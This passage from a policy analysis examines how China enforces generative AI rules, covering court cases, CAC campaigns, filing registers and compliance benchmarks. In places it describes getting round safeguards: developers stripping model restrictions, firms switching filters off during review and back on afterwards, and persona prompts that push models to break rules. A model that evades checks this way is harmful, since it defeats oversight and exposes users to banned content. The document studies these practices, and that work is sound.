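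法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a similar result at a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province. Six people had built a chatbot that also produced obscene images and launched it on an overseas platform in January 2025. It generated more than 370,000 still images and took in about 170,000 yuan, less than a twentieth of AlienChat's fees. The court nevertheless fined the six and sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. It rejected the argument that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions, because the developers had built the system in which users made those choices. None of the six appealed.

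In both cases, the courts punished people who had deliberately removed a model's restrictions to sell obscene content. AlienChat's developers had also skipped the assessment, but the courts convicted them of obscenity offences, not of failing to file. The rulings are therefore of little use in predicting what would happen to a developer whose filed model produces banned material despite a serious effort to prevent it. The Rongchang case, with its deadline and warning, is probably a better guide, at least for a first violation.

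### What a company can challenge

The Interim Measures contain no appeal procedure, so a company has to use the general rules on administrative penalties. A Chongqing land-planning authority describes the rights under those rules in a notice about its own penalties. Before the decision, the accused party can respond to the allegations and ask for a hearing. Afterwards, it can sue in court or, within 60 days, request administrative reconsideration, which is a review by a higher authority. An AI company that receives a fine or a formal warning can in principle use the same procedures.

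A company that fails the assessment is in a weaker position, because officials have returned its application without punishing it, and filing is formally not a licence. The company could argue in court that repeated returns amount to an unlawful refusal, but it would be suing the regulator whose approval it needs for this model and probably the next one. For most companies, it makes more sense to ask what officials want and try again.

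AlienChat's developers appealed, and the last judgment came almost 15 months after the first. In January 2026 the appeal court adjourned to consider whether it needed expert evidence on how the model worked, and it held a second hearing in May. The court was willing to look closely at the technology, but the developers got that scrutiny only once they were on criminal trial.

### How often officials stop a leading developer

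No well-known Chinese developer in the cases above disappeared from the market, though some should have if failing the assessment regularly kept major products off it. The *Financial Times* named ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI among the companies the CAC had required to take part in its review. Alibaba's chatbot was already available when the article appeared, and ByteDance had at least three AI products on the market in April 2026.

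Apple is a clearer example of a long wait. It launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, but the CAC did not announce the Chinese filing until July 2026. The review can't account for all of that delay, because Apple also had to find Chinese partners whose models it could use. ChatGPT is the most prominent product that the Chinese public still can't legally use, but OpenAI itself began blocking access from China in July 2024.

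The number of filings doesn't show how many services fail either, because the CAC doesn't publish the number of applicants. China had 611 filed services on 1 November 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025), and 1,245 a year later, an increase of 634. If 700 services applied, about 9 percent failed or were still waiting. If 1,300 applied, 51 percent did.

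Officials also have a reason to avoid stopping the strongest companies. People familiar with the government's thinking said that the authorities don't want to overregulate, because that could leave China in the second tier of the AI race (Woo, 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, *Wall Street Journal*). This would explain why a leading developer gets another chance instead of a refusal. But a strict system could produce the same pattern if companies took the threat seriously enough to fix their models before applying.

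A delay can still be expensive, especially for a start-up with a single product. The start-up can't offer that product to the Chinese public until it passes, and has to keep paying its staff in the meantime. Alibaba can keep selling the services it has already filed while it waits for approval of a new model. Two failed attempts might use up most of the start-up's money but only inconvenience Alibaba.

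## Enforcement by campaign in China and whether it suits AI risk

The CAC does much of its visible AI enforcement in campaigns that last a few months. It announces the targets. Local offices and large platforms then search for violations, and afterwards the CAC publishes totals and a few example cases. This approach can reach thousands of products quickly. But research on similar campaigns in other fields suggests companies often start breaking the rules again once the inspectors leave, which is a bigger problem for rare and severe harms than for fake videos.

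### How a Qinglang campaign runs

*Qinglang*, or "Clear and Bright", is the CAC's annual series of campaigns against online misconduct. Companies get some warning before a campaign starts. In February 2025 the CAC said AI misuse would be a central focus of that year's series, as China Daily (2025) reported, and the AI campaign began about two months later. The CAC announced the 2026 AI campaign on 30 April and said it would last four months, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

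Each campaign starts with a central notice that lists the targets. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* gives the 2026 list in English, with seven targets for each of two phases. The first phase was mostly about AI products and the companies behind them. Its list began with failure to file a large model, followed by weak safety filters, problems with training data, and data poisoning, which means planting false material so that models repeat it. The remaining targets were missing labels, the use of AI for illegal acts such as network attacks, and poor security management of open-source models. The second phase was mostly about content, including false information, impersonation, vulgar or violent material, and low-quality "digital garbage".

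Provincial offices then carry out the campaign, each with its own mix of methods. In 2026 Beijing's office combined routine patrols and technical screening with checks by the platforms themselves, while Guangdong's also used on-site supervision and regulatory talks, according to the CAC's notice of 6 July 2026. Jiangsu's office took public reports of five kinds of violation, and the CAC opened a national channel for such reports.

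Platforms do much of the searching for violations. The central notice told local offices to make platforms inspect and correct themselves, and Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store's review. During the second phase, large platforms such as Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu published 46 announcements about their own enforcement.

When a campaign ends, the CAC publishes totals and model cases to warn others. Its notice of 2 September 2026 has seven groups of cases. Six concern social media accounts that, for example, faked disaster scenes or put celebrities' faces into vulgar videos. Only the last group concerns AI products. It covers four services whose AI agents contained pornographic material or other content harmful to minors. Operators that refused to correct the problem faced warnings, fines, removal or closure, but the CAC didn't specify which service received which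 penalty.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The first AI campaign under the Qinglang name began on 30 April 2025 and was planned for three months. According to China Daily (2025), its first phase targeted illegal AI applications and missing labels, and its second targeted people who used AI to impersonate others or spread rumours and pornography. The 2025 figures below come from Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, and the 2026 figures come from the CAC's two notices.

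| | 2025, first phase (reported 20 June) | 2026, first phase (reported 6 July) | 2026, second phase (reported 2 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products handled | Over 3,500 AI products | Over 14,000 AI products | Over 2,400 websites, apps and similar products |
| Items of content removed | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.6 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

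The first phase of 2026 also led to the removal of more than 1,300 AI-related goods from sale and of nine open-source datasets.

Officials handled four times as many products in the first phase of the 2026 campaign as in the first phase of the 2025 one. The 2026 phase was about two weeks longer, so the weekly rate roughly tripled. Part of the increase may come from new rules. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) points out that the labelling rules took effect in September 2025, after the first campaign had ended. An app that was legal without labels in June 2025 could therefore break the rules a year later.

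The CAC also enforces between the main campaigns. In February 2026 it announced that a narrower drive against unlabelled AI content had led to penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

### What the totals measure

These totals measure how much officials and platforms did, but they are poor evidence of how many companies follow the rules. The CAC doesn't publish how many products its offices inspected, how many violations they missed or how many removed products came back under another name.

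Sources disagree on what the figure of 3,500 counts. Xinhua counted 3,500 products in 2025, but Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, reported 3,500 violations, and one product can have several. "Handled" could mean anything from a correction to a permanent closure.

In the 2025 campaign, Shanghai's regulator had about 2,700 AI agents taken down but penalised only three services for failing to meet registration requirements, TechNode reported. An agent can be as small as a chatbot character set up by one user on a large platform. If Shanghai's figures cover roughly the same weeks as the national total of 3,500, agents like these could make up most of that total, and officials might have caught very few unfiled models. Unfiled models were first on the target list in 2026, but the CAC didn't report how many of the 14,000 products fell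 into that category.

The CAC's totals for all of 2025, which cover all internet rules and not only those on AI, raise the same doubt. Regulators summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings, fined 521 operators and shut down 9,637 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026). MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that local branches carried out the enforcement, which covered online content, data security and personal information.

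Regulators handled 14,000 AI products in about ten weeks of 2026, more than the number of websites and apps of every kind that they shut down in all of 2025. Enforcement may have grown a lot, but it seems likely that many of these products were agents or other small products, or that their operators only had to fix something.

A better test would be to randomly sample public AI services before a campaign, just after it and six months later, and count how many lacked a filing each time. The published totals can't replace this test, because a higher total could mean that officials worked harder, that more companies broke the rules, or that the CAC counted smaller units.

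### Why regulators use campaigns

Chinese campaigns usually pool the resources of several agencies and involve the public and the media, as the legal scholar Feng Jia explains in *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance and the Way Forward* (2019). The usual explanation for campaigns is that regulators have too few staff for the number of companies they oversee.

Smartphone apps are hard to police through individual investigations. There are millions of them, and the US Federal Trade Commission takes an average of 294 days to complete an investigation under the country's children's privacy law, according to *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025). Since 2019, China has instead run repeated privacy campaigns, in which the industry ministry makes app stores and private testing firms do much of the checking. By June 2022 the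 ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps and had at least 3,000 of them removed from stores. That is about one in a thousand, but companies usually get five working days to fix a problem before removal, so the number of apps that were changed is probably much higher.

Campaigns also help the central government control its own local officials, who may prefer to protect a local employer. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) studies environmental inspections that Beijing started in late 2015. Central teams spent four to five weeks in each province, checking the local environmental authorities as well as the polluters. Over two years they punished more than 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. AI regulation has a similar conflict of interest, since some local governments advertise or subsidise local companies' filings.

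### Whether the effects last

Pollution is a useful test case because instruments record it continuously, whether or not an inspector is present. Karplus and Wu used such records from coal power plants and found that sulfur dioxide concentrations fell by 25 to 27 percent on average during the inspections. Concentrations were back at their earlier level about two months after the inspectors left.

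Karplus and Wu considered three reasons why plants might have polluted too much: managers might not have known that it mattered, might not have known how to reduce it, or might have had too little incentive. The results fit weak incentives best. Plants cleaned up at once, partly by producing less electricity, and then went back to polluting as before, whereas pollution should have stayed low if managers had only needed to learn how to reduce it. Plants answerable to the central government went back fastest, even though it had sent the inspectors. Citizens could file complaints during the inspections, but this didn't make the improvement last longer.

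Other studies of the same inspections had different findings. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that the first round had a lasting effect, mainly on sulfur dioxide and coarse particles. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found reductions in only three of six pollutants, not including sulfur dioxide. The results may differ partly because of what the studies measured, since city air contains pollution from many sources besides power plants. Short clean-ups before political events seem to have done worse. Research described in BIV's *How China’s quick blue-sky fixes make pollution worse* found that the air was often dirtier afterwards than before.

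The best evidence for lasting effects comes from inspections that the government repeats. *Regularized campaigns as a new institution for effective governance* draws on several confidential government datasets about individual firms. Before the central inspections, economically influential firms violated more environmental standards than others and faced fewer penalties. Once the inspections became regular, these gaps narrowed considerably, including between inspections. A firm that expects inspectors to return has more reason to keep its pollution-control equipment running. The AI campaign has taken place two years in a row, so it may be becoming regular too.

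The privacy campaigns had mixed results too. Jing and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers and other technical staff who had prepared apps for the reviews. Six said the campaigns had reduced the number of apps that invade privacy, and one recalled a flashlight app from before the campaigns that signed users up for charges without permission. But six also worried about evasion. One said companies commonly switch off forbidden data collection remotely while an app store reviews their app, then switch it back on after approval. An AI company could do the same with a chatbot's filters or system prompt, which it can change on its own servers without sending the store a new version.

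### Which companies get hit

No regulator can pursue every violation, so some selective enforcement is unavoidable. In the AI campaigns, officials have mostly acted against social media accounts and little-known products, and have largely treated the leading developers as helpers.

In the July 2026 notice, for example, the CAC presented five well-known companies as models of good conduct. It praised Huawei for its app-store checks, Alibaba for better matching and blocking of illegal content, and Zhipu for reviewing conversations in which a user's intention changes partway through. It also praised MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its AI, and DeepSeek for building checks for malicious samples into its data processing. In September the CAC praised ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for screening their chatbots' training data and restricting prohibited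 output. It printed the names of the praised companies and products in full but replaced parts of the offenders' names with asterisks.

This praise is weak evidence that a company follows the rules. The CAC published no test results for the measures it described. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was on the September list, although the CAC had publicly faulted three other ByteDance products in April, two days before it announced the campaign. The leading developers may well have better safeguards than an anonymous companion app. But the CAC depends on large companies to search their own platforms and app stores, and it may not want to punish them.

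Being large doesn't always protect a company from scrutiny. Engineers interviewed by Jing and colleagues believed that app stores gave the most popular apps, such as the ride-hailing service Didi, an extra manual review and checked obscure ones mainly with software. Checking popular apps more closely makes sense, because a violation in one harms more people. The influential polluters, by contrast, faced less scrutiny until the inspections became regular.

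Tolerance also depends on industrial policy. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, finds a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they fear falling behind. Between 2020 and 2022 they halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Then ChatGPT appeared, growth slowed, and the United States restricted chip exports. The CAC softened its draft rules for generative AI after scholars criticised them and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied for changes.

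The enforcement cycle has been harder to interpret since early 2025, when the success of DeepSeek's R1 model restored confidence in Chinese technology while the economy remained weak. Officials may treat the same conduct differently from year to year even when the rules stay the same, so a period with few penalties could reflect their wish for growth more than good behaviour by companies. Outside observers should therefore be careful about relying on a company's clean record.

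The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the approach may also be looser because a chatbot answers one user at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan spreads less easily than a viral post. That is a sensible reason to tolerate some political slips, but it doesn't apply to severe misuse, because a single user with good instructions for making a pathogen may be able to cause a disaster.

### A worked example of deterrence

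Whether a campaign deters violations depends on how many inspections the regulator can carry out and whether companies can predict the campaign. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a company can save 100,000 yuan a month by leaving out a safety measure, such as staff who monitor its chatbot. If inspectors catch it, it pays 5 million yuan. The company cares only about money, so it complies in any month in which the expected penalty is higher than the saving:

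chance of detection × 5,000,000 > 100,000

This is true whenever the monthly chance of detection is above 2 percent. Suppose the company knows the inspection schedule, and the regulator has enough inspectors for an average monthly chance of 3 percent. The regulator can spread them evenly over the year or use them all in a three-month campaign, which raises the chance to 12 percent for those months and lowers it to zero for the other nine. A regulator with a third of the budget can choose between 1 percent all year and 4 percent for three months.

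| | Monthly chance of detection | Expected penalty for a month of violation | Months of compliance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget, steady | 3% | 150,000 yuan | 12 |
| Larger budget, campaign | 12% for three months, then 0 | 600,000 yuan, then 0 | 3 |
| Smaller budget, steady | 1% | 50,000 yuan | 0 |
| Smaller budget, campaign | 4% for three months, then 0 | 200,000 yuan, then 0 | 3 |

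With the larger budget, the campaign does worse than steady inspection. The company would comply at any chance of detection above 2 percent, so most of the extra inspections in those three months achieve nothing, and the regulator loses compliance for the other nine. The regulator with the smaller budget can get compliance only through a campaign. In this example, a three-month campaign beats steady inspection when the average chance of detection is between 0.5 and 2 percent. This is the economic logic behind campaigns by regulators with few staff.

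The result changes if the company can't tell which three months the campaign covers. With the larger budget, it faces a one-in-four chance each month of a 12 percent risk, which averages 3 percent, so it complies all year. With the smaller budget, the average is only 1 percent, and the company never complies. A regulator with very few inspectors may therefore do better to announce its campaign.

Field evidence suggests that inspections work better when they are unpredictable, at least for some violations. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports an experiment on illegal sales of hake, a fish, that varied the inspection schedule between markets. Visits on a fixed schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 in the morning, had no statistically significant effect, while unpredictable visits clearly reduced sales of fresh hake. *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice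 in China's Land Market* (2026) recounts a Chinese anticorruption official's warning that if inspections of officials followed a pattern, those under inspection would notice it and turn to "falsification and cover-up".

Companies can predict much about the AI campaigns. Both began at the end of April, and the CAC announced how long each would last. In 2026 it also published the second phase's targets about two months before that phase started. But violators can still be caught between campaigns, as the labelling drive in February 2026 shows, and the pre-launch assessment continues all year. The example therefore exaggerates how safe a violator would be in the other nine months.

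It also covers only measures that a company can switch on and off. Some measures instead have a single upfront cost, say 500,000 yuan, and can't be undone. Assume the company pays the penalty each time inspectors catch it without the measure. With the smaller budget, its expected penalty is then 600,000 yuan a year under either schedule, so it buys the measure. Filing a model is closer to this case than monitoring is, because most of the work comes at the start. A campaign against unfiled models could therefore have a more lasting effect than one against careless moderation.

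### Campaigns and severe AI risks

Speed is also the main attraction of campaigns for severe risks. If researchers found that a popular open-source model gave useful help with biological weapons, Chinese officials could ask every large app store and code-sharing site to remove it at the same time. Investigating each site separately might take an agency months. A campaign can also set priorities for a whole country. Huawei changed its app-store review after the 2026 notice put unfiled models first, and such a change can outlast the campaign.

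Campaigns favour harms that officials can see and count. Anyone can recognise a fake flood video, and a platform can delete thousands of them in a day. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialists and careful tests, and the result may be a single entry in a table. Local officials who want to report large numbers have little reason to spend time on it. The pollution research hints at the same problem. "Miracle Drug" found falls in three pollutants, which were in line with those the central government used to assess local performance.

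Campaigns could target severe risks, because the central government chooses the targets. It has partly done so already. The 2026 list included AI-assisted network attacks and the management of high-risk open-source models, and MiniMax was praised for stopping misuse that a Western safety framework might also cover. But local officials can only enforce what they can test. The national standard has no test for help with weapons or for loss of control, so someone would have to write those tests before a campaign could cover either risk.

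Backsliding after a campaign is a more serious problem for AI than for many other products because some of the most important safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, are among the easiest to turn off. Regular campaigns might reduce backsliding, as they seem to have done among polluters, and unannounced checks in between would help further. But neither could undo the release of a dangerous open-source model, because a later campaign can remove the model from websites but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

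Catastrophes may also give no warning. Karplus and Wu describe crackdowns as a response to behaviour that has become more common than the authorities will accept. That works for fraud or vulgar videos, where officials can learn of the problem from the number of complaints, but a disaster that has never happened produces none. A permanent inspectorate would lack this information too, and governments can act on a near miss or an accident abroad. But a permanent system of tests before launch checks every model within its scope, including those that nobody is worried about yet.

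In the invented example, the foreseeable campaign gets the company to comply for three months out of twelve. If harm is equally likely in every month of violation, the campaign prevents a quarter of it. That is a real improvement for spam, and officials who still see too much spam can extend the campaign. If the harm is a catastrophe, they might learn that three months was too short only after it has happened.

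## What outsiders can learn about Chinese assessments

An outsider can usually find out whether a company has filed an AI service in China, but not how its model did in the tests. The CAC publishes lists of services that passed. It doesn't publish test scores, the official questions, the companies' self-assessment reports, or a list of applications that officials sent back or companies withdrew. Researchers can test many of the models themselves and learn a lot about how they behave, but much less about whether they passed the official test.

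### Two registers that are easy to confuse

The CAC publishes separate lists for algorithm and large-model filings. In November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the algorithm list. The large-model list is much shorter, with 611 services at the start of that month and, according to the CAC's latest notice, 1,245 by 31 October 2026.

About 3,900 of the algorithm entries were for generative AI services. Mistaking these for large-model filings would have overstated the number of filed services more than sixfold. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combines the two lists and counts 3,739 generative tools in April 2025, 505 of them from the newer list. The CAC reported only 346 filed services for the end of March, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). Local registrations probably account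 for most of the difference between 505 and 346.

The format of a filing number helps to show which list it comes from. In Trivium China's data, a large-model filing number typically consists of a place or type of owner, a name and a date. For example, ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116 belongs to a model from Alibaba's logistics company in Zhejiang province. An algorithm filing number is a long string of digits.

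The CAC releases the algorithm entries as Word documents and offers no search tool, so researchers have to download the batches and combine them. Trivium China put its records in a spreadsheet, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes another dataset of who is building what, where and when. Such datasets are useful for studying the industry, showing for instance that 76 percent of the organisations in the algorithm register have only one entry, but they contain nothing about test results.

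Pi and colleagues compare the Chinese system with the British register of algorithms used by public bodies, which had roughly 80 records by 2025. Users can search the register by organisation, function or stage of deployment, and the records describe how each tool works and what effects it may have. But no regulator reviews these descriptions, and a department that leaves out a tool faces no formal penalty. The Chinese system gives the public less detail, but officials check the company's evidence before keeping it confidential.

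The easiest way to check a single product is to start with the product itself. The CAC tells providers to show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product details page. An investigator can look up that number in the published lists. If the number is missing from the product, the company may have skipped the filing, or it may have filed and failed to display the number.

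### A total that never goes down

Outsiders can also use the CAC's announcements for a simple check on withdrawals. The table's 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and its 2025 figures come from MLex. For 2026, the January and February figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, the March and April figures also from Digital Policy Alert, the May and June figures from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the July and August figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The last row comes from the CAC's notice.

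| Period | New filings | Total filed | New registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | | 302 | | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 (calculated) | 49 | 530 (calculated) |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

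The CAC's total of filed services always grows by exactly the number of new filings. Either no filed service left the list in 22 months, or the CAC doesn't subtract those that do. The second seems much more likely, because some products must have closed in such a crowded market. The figure of 1,245 therefore probably counts every service that has ever completed a filing. It doesn't show how many are still running or how many have since been removed by officials.

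### What DeepSeek's filing shows

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the R1 model, is a good example of what outsiders can learn from filings. CGTN reported that it was on the CAC's list of filed generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Pi and colleagues found two DeepSeek entries in the separate algorithm register, the first in a batch from June 2024. Trivium China counted three DeepSeek entries across both lists, which is consistent with one generative AI filing and two algorithm filings.

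| Question | What the public record supports |
|---|---|
| Did DeepSeek complete a large-model filing? | Proved, by 31 March 2025 at the latest |
| Did it submit a security assessment? | Strongly suggested, because the procedure requires one |
| Did its model reach the standard's qualified rate? | Suggested, but the standard is only recommended and the score is secret |
| Did it pass on the first attempt? | Unknown |
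| Which version did officials test? | Unknown, though it can't have been one that didn't exist yet |
| Did officials test later versions? | Unknown |
| Can the model help someone make a weapon? | Unknown, and the national standard has no test for this |

The biggest problem for anyone who uses DeepSeek today is that the filing, from March 2025 or earlier, can't have included a test of later versions. The company released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025 and its successor, V3.2, in December, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts New AI Models to Rival Google and OpenAI* (2025). Previews of V4 Flash and V4 Pro followed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026). DeepSeek may have done new assessments for these models, as the standard recommends after an important update, and officials may have checked the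 results, but neither step would necessarily leave a public record.

Some changes become public. A headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple Intelligence completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026, months after its filing for phones. But Apple was extending its service to new kinds of device, so the case doesn't show whether a company that puts a new model behind an existing chatbot has to repeat the official tests.

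### Testing the service and the weights

A tester without access to the official results can put questions to the public chatbot. The answers show what users get, but they come from the whole product, including its filters and system prompt. If the chatbot declines a question, the tester often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. The company can also change the product at any time, so the tester should record the date and ask each question more than once.

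Open weights allow a second test. DeepSeek says in *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* that it releases all its model weights for free download, so a researcher can run a model on a separate computer without the company's filters. Testing the model this way measures something close to what the official qualified rate measures.

Comparing the two tests gives an estimate of how many unacceptable answers the filters stop. Suppose a researcher asks both versions the same 1,000 questions, and 850 answers from the downloaded model are acceptable, compared with 970 from the public service. The downloaded model's rate is 85 percent, below the standard's 90 percent, although users of the service see acceptable answers 97 percent of the time. The filters and other parts of the product have removed a net 120 of the 150 unacceptable answers. The comparison only works if the service runs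 the same model as the downloaded version, and the company may have changed one without the other.

Outsiders have reason to test a model's weights as well as the services that use it. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project, a research group, describes modified versions of DeepSeek's open model from which developers had tried to remove the censorship. The models still gave answers that steered users towards official views. At least some of the political control was therefore in the weights, where turning off a filter would not remove it.

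The group tested models from ten companies, including firms that had built products on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this steering. It also found that several Chinese models gave up dangerous information more easily in English than in Chinese. Companies may have concentrated their safety work on Chinese because the official assessment does, but the study doesn't establish this. The study was qualitative and produced no pass rate to compare with the Chinese standard's. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body with an interest in foreign influence, funded it.

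### Building a test from the published standard

The standard names the 31 risks, so outsiders can write their own questions about them. The largest recent attempt is *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In it, researchers from Tongji University in Shanghai gave 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese. They took 2,100 from a public set of questions from Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and wrote the other 203 about China's constitution. Of the questions they wrote, 90 tested knowledge of facts, 90 tested understanding of the law, and 23 tested whether models could apply it to a situation.

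Three AI models judged each answer independently, and the majority decided. Legal experts reviewed a sample of disagreements, and the researchers used the corrections to give the judges better instructions. Five of the 11 non-Chinese models met the compliance threshold. The paper gives exact results for ten of the 20 models:

| Model and developer | Compliant answers | Score when given the constitution's text |
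|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 (Anthropic) | 98.3% | 93% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 98.0% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 96.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 95.7% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 91.6% | 100% |
| Gemma2-27B (Google) | 89.0% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-7B (DeepSeek) | 86.4% | 30% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (Google) | 84.2% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | 76.0% | 39% |
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | 73.2% | 58% |

For the last column, the researchers gave the model the full constitution and checked whether it applied the right principles. A refusal alone wasn't enough. Gemini did well here, so it could apply the constitution when told to, even though it often gave non-compliant answers otherwise.

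Chinese models did better on average in all six categories. Their lead was largest on the constitution and "socialist core values", and much smaller on commercial violations. It grew when the researchers told the models to adopt a dangerous persona and not to refuse. Average compliance then fell from 97.0 to 90.6 percent among the Chinese models tested and from 88.6 to 61.4 percent among the others. A foreign model that looks compliant in an ordinary test may therefore be much easier to prompt into breaking the rules.

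The choice of judge can decide whether a model passes. Cui and colleagues compared their system with the majority verdict of three legal experts on 249 sampled questions. The reported percentages imply that 22 answers broke the rules. A single AI judge without expert feedback caught 13 of them and wrongly flagged five acceptable answers, while the full system caught 21 and wrongly flagged two. Suppose each method made errors at the same rates on a model whose true qualified rate is 88 percent. The model would score about 91 percent with the single judge and pass under the Chinese standard, but it would score about 88 percent with the full system and fail. These error rates are rough because they are based on only 22 violations, but an outsider who relies on a single AI judge could easily get the wrong result.

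The experts didn't always agree either. Their agreement score was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Officials presumably face the same borderline cases, and outsiders don't know how they decide them.

### Reading what companies disclose

Company documents can add details that the registers leave out, though they seldom include test results. DeepSeek says in its description of its models that it carries out safety assessments and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The description gives no scores or filing number.

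DeepSeek is also vague about its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept to the standard's 5 percent limit on data sources. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, scores what the company discloses. DeepSeek got four points on the first 15 questions, which are all about data. It lost points for not naming its main public datasets or its web crawler, and without those names nobody outside the company can sample the sources.

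Official press notices sometimes give more detail than the registers. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant passed a review by several national authorities, including the CAC. It also names the underlying AI technology, Skylark from Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform. An investigator could then ask whether Mercedes-Benz's filing relied on tests of ByteDance's model.

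Stock-exchange filings are worth checking because companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors about legal risks. A prospectus may mention a delayed approval or a penalty that the CAC never announced. Interviews can reveal more. The Hangzhou employee, for example, told the *Financial Times* about a failed first attempt. But companies word prospectuses carefully, and an anonymous employee may know only part of what happened.

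Foreign investigations are another source of information. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes a wave of regulatory scrutiny of DeepSeek after R1 appeared, including by data protection authorities. Those authorities can demand documents that a researcher can't get. But they apply their own countries' laws, so a finding that DeepSeek mishandled personal data in Europe wouldn't show that it failed a content test in China.

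### Why a pass outside is not an official pass

Benchmark results don't always match the filing record. GPT-5.1 scored 95.7 percent, but the Chinese public can't legally use ChatGPT. DeepSeek-7B scored 86.4 percent, below the standard's threshold, yet DeepSeek has a filed service. These mismatches don't show that officials made a mistake, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and DeepSeek-7B is a small open model that may have little in common with the version officials tested.

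Even with the right model, an outside test would leave several gaps. The official questions are secret and differ from those in public benchmarks, which developers can train a model to answer. A model can also score well by refusing anything borderline, as Cui and colleagues point out, whereas the official assessment limits refusals. The assessment also covers training data, keyword lists and staff procedures, which a tester can't check by asking a chatbot questions.

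A failed outside test is also hard to interpret, for much the same reasons. It is stronger evidence when the tester uses the filed version, several judges and many questions on each risk, and when the model scores far below the threshold. Under those conditions, an unlucky choice of questions would not easily explain a raw rate of 60 percent. Such a rate would suggest that the model had changed since the filing, that officials had applied a much looser test, or that they had relied too heavily on the company's own results.

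### What the CAC would have to publish

The most useful addition would be a short test record for each filing. It would list the exact model version, the date of the official test, the qualified rate, the refusal rates, and whether officials or the company produced each figure. For open models, the CAC could add a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model file. Anyone who downloaded the model could then check that it was the one officials had tested. Outsiders would still have to take closed models on trust, because they can't inspect the file that runs on the company's servers. When a company replaced its model, a dated update could show whether officials had tested the new one.

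Outsiders would also need to know how officials judge answers. The CAC could release old questions with sample answers and the officials' verdicts, since publishing the current questions would help companies train their models to pass. Researchers could then check whether their own judges agree with the officials before they test a model. The records on training data are harder to publish because they may contain trade secrets, but a summary of how many sources officials sampled, and how many failed, would reveal much less.

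The missing figures on refusals would be the easiest to supply. Every two months, the CAC could publish the number of applications received, returned, withdrawn and pending alongside the totals it already announces. Outsiders could then calculate how often applications fail, and the CAC would not have to name any company or reveal trade secrets.

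## How a Western developer enforces its own safety policy

A Western developer does for itself most of what the CAC and its provincial offices do in China. It sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the model may launch. Directors, trustees, staff and outside reviewers can object, but few of them can stop a release. When Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, its policy did not automatically stop or delay any model.

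### From threshold to release at Anthropic

In the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes a procedure with roughly five steps:

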